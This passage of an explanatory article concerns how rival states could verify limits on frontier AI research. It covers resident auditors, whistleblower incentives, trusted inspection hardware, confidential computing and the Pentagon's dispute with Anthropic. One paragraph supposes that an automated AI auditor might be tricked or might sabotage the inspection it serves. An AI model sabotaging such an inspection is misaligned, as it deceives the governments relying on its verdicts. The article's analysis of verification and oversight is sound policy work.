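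*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is more specific about staffing. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The institute's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Representatives of some member states would staff a technical body, though Scher does not insist on this design in his 2026 paper.

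The body would place full-time auditors inside organisations that were likely to break the rules. Scher's model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Resident auditors would see more than visiting ones, including new customers and sudden changes in a project. Scher wants auditors to look for forbidden research, so they would need different instructions to look for military use.

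The nuclear comparison also leaves out a large political difference. The commission's inspectors watch American plants for the American government. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) distinguishes checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme is in fact civilian from arms control checks between states, and complains that writers on AI often switch freely between the two. An American company might tolerate a resident inspector from an American agency, but American and Chinese companies would probably resist inspectors from each other's countries.

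Each government could instead inspect its own companies while an international body checks the governments' work. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national regulation. Countries that took part would be rewarded with access to advanced chips. This arrangement would keep foreigners further from company secrets, but the agency would have to establish that national inspectors were not protecting their own army. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify AI agreements, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

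The third proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), has authors from both countries. Shih, Song and colleagues published it through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit. They discuss checking AI commitments through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and treat these approaches as complementary. They write that practical arrangements both countries could accept will require more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

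| Proposal | Who would staff the body | Who would build the equipment | How it would shield secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | A government or a third party | Suppliers whose designs both sides have examined | Secure computers release only short answers |
| Scher | Possibly representatives of some member states, with resident auditors | Depends on the method, and several methods need no new hardware | Automated reviewers report only possible violations |
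| Shih and colleagues | Left to further research and discussion | Research that both countries trust | Proof-based checks could limit disclosure |

The proposals also differ in how much they depend on people. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would probably be the best ways to find secret projects. He suggests paying informants, as the American financial regulator does with 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and offering them and their families asylum. Staff would be especially useful for finding military work, because those who prepare the data or deal with the customer know things that power meters don't record.

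Large projects involve many potential informants. Baker and colleagues count 287 people in the published contributor list for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 in the one for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. For a team of ten adapting the finished model for an army, it would be 10%. A government would choose such a team for its loyalty, and the team may shrink as AI does more of the work.

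### Equipment that both sides trust

Whistleblower programmes could start without new technology, but the proposals for sensors and recomputation depend on equipment that both sides trust. A power meter built by the inspected company might understate consumption, and one built by the rival state might contain a transmitter. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that even jointly developed infrastructure could carry hidden backdoors.

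Baker and colleagues give the most detailed proposal for inspection devices that both states could trust. All parties would use the same simple design, publish it, and let each other's experts examine it. The inspected state would watch the devices being made, scan them for additions, and take a random sample apart. It could also keep them off the internet. The inspecting state would seal the devices and return to look for tampering.

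One proposal for recomputation is a small trusted cluster, with control split between the two sides. The inspecting side would supply, guard and operate the computers, because it has to trust their results. The inspected side would control the room, and could block radio signals, supervise the operators, and search them as they left. These controls would let a great deal of information enter the room but only a short, agreed answer leave.

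This arrangement resembles an inspection by rivals, since each side guards against the cheating it fears most. It doesn't require a neutral expert, who might be impossible to find in a field with so few specialists. It would work less well if both sides wanted to hide the same thing from other countries, for instance that they were training forbidden military models.

Building verification into the AI chips would give inspectors the most detailed view. A chip could sign a record of the code and data it used, or refuse to run unapproved work. But the inspected state owns the chips and can spend as long as it likes attacking them. Hardware security has a poor record even against much weaker opponents. Baker and colleagues describe a graduate student with a laptop who broke a certified Intel security component. If states found a flaw that software couldn't fix, they might have to replace the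 chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million would cost $120 billion.

External devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. But precise accounting might require a device for every chip, which would mean installing millions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that inspectors can often make up for missing technology by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that existing hardware could support checks on some agreements, while others would need major investment.

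"We don't have trust and we can't verify," David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said of China in September, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is largely right about the technical methods, most of which nobody has built or tested against a determined state. But he overstates the difficulty of verifying a limited agreement, because inspectors could already count chips and interview staff. He also opposes slowing American AI development, which gives him a reason to emphasise the obstacles.

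Rival states have tested verification equipment together before. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods for measuring the size of a blast. Neither side had to trust the other's readings in advance. In a similar trial, two rival states could connect their sensors to a small civilian cluster running an openly published model. The cluster's owner could secretly run extra work on some days, and each state's team would try to identify those days. The trial would measure misses and false alarms without exposing a valuable model.

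### When better assurance exposes more secrets

A trial with an openly published model avoids the strongest objection to real inspections, which is that whatever helps an inspector detect violations may also help her government in a conflict. An article in War on the Rocks, an outlet on military affairs, compares the problem with the nuclear test talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could have settled whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, but they could also have spied. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the tests that needed inspectors.

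A large AI cluster may run commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work at the same time. An inspector who measures its power use and network traffic could learn where its bottlenecks are and which projects belong to the security services. Even summary reports collected over months might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips in a crisis.

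According to War on the Rocks, progress in AI makes this problem worse because better analysis would find more violations in the same data but also more secrets, including in data that a rival stored years earlier. If governments respond by releasing less data, they leave more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks.

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors can check a narrow claim without seeing the underlying secrets. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter Amodo, argues that model weights and data can stay hidden during such checks. Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about the weights or data.

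Limiting how much information leaves a secure computer gives strong protection against someone copying the model stored on it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. One yes-or-no answer a day for ten years would release at most about 3,650 bits.

Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried a version of this using confidential computing, in which a chip runs only a program the parties have approved and keeps their data encrypted from each other. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the approach could work at scale today. It could work for organisations that broadly trust each other, but a rival state would attack the hardware much harder than any participant in that trial had reason to.

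An article in War on the Rocks proposes a stricter test called filterability. The inspected state must be able to confirm what the system collected, kept and disclosed, rather than rely on a promise that inspectors will ignore the rest. The article suggests that a secretariat run by both countries could receive narrow reports on chip use and ask for managed access only when something looked wrong. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether filtering would work against a state.

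These replies are much more convincing for compute limits than for military purpose. A computer can check whether a run exceeded 5 × 10^26 operations without revealing how the model works. To check whether images came from a weapons programme, it needs a definition that covers cases the negotiators didn't foresee. A narrow definition would be easy to evade, while a broad one would send many innocent cases to human inspectors, who would then have to look at the secrets.

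An AI auditor might ease the conflict. It could read all the data, ask follow-up questions and report only a verdict, and its operators could then erase its memory. Scher proposes automated reviewers of this kind for a company's code, with humans stepping in only when needed. He warns that the company might trick the reviewer, or that the reviewer might sabotage the inspection. Each government would also suspect a model that the other had trained, so both would need to inspect the auditor first.

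### Government testers and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Since machines can't yet make these judgements, governments may turn to their own testing institutes, which have skilled staff and security clearances. But these governments' armed forces want to use the models, so the institutes are interested parties too.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how strong that interest can be. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use the company's Claude model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

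In August, a federal court in California had instead found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dispute was about what the government could do with a finished model, so even a complete record of Claude's training could not have settled it.

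If an American institute inspected an American training run and told China that the run had no military purpose, China would have good reason to doubt it. Even if the institute sat in a different department from the Pentagon, as the American testing centre CAISI does, both would serve the same president. China would more readily believe the institute if it reported forbidden military work by its own side.

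Chinese state testers would have the same conflict over Chinese models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the American National Security Agency and the Chinese military among the bodies with a stake in model testing. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the National Security Agency was one of three agencies that in September accused six Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities. Like the rival inspectors in Antarctica, its experts would therefore be more believable if they cleared a Chinese training run than if they reported a violation.

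Antarctic stations, however, hold comparatively few secrets. At an AI company, the rival state whose finding of no military use would persuade most people also has the most to gain from stealing the model. Mixed teams of experts from the rival states, working in a room that no single state controls, could reduce this danger, but each government would have to accept that its own experts might sign a finding against it.

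Companies would not be neutral witnesses either. Anthropic had publicly opposed some military uses, so outsiders would have a reason to believe it if it reported that its model had no such use. But it also sells to governments and had just seen how much a dispute with one could hurt it. An employee who reported forbidden military work to a foreign inspector would take a larger risk, since her own government might treat this as espionage. The asylum Scher proposes would help only if she could leave the country.

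The two governments agreed in September to continue talks on AI, and an analyst told The Straits Times that they might discuss the use of AI in weapons at later meetings. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends using the talks to prepare verification measures. The appeals court's reasoning suggests that agreeing on equipment will be hard. The majority accepted the US government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If the government sees an American developer this way, it would be even more reluctant to let a device that China had helped design monitor the chips the US military relies on.
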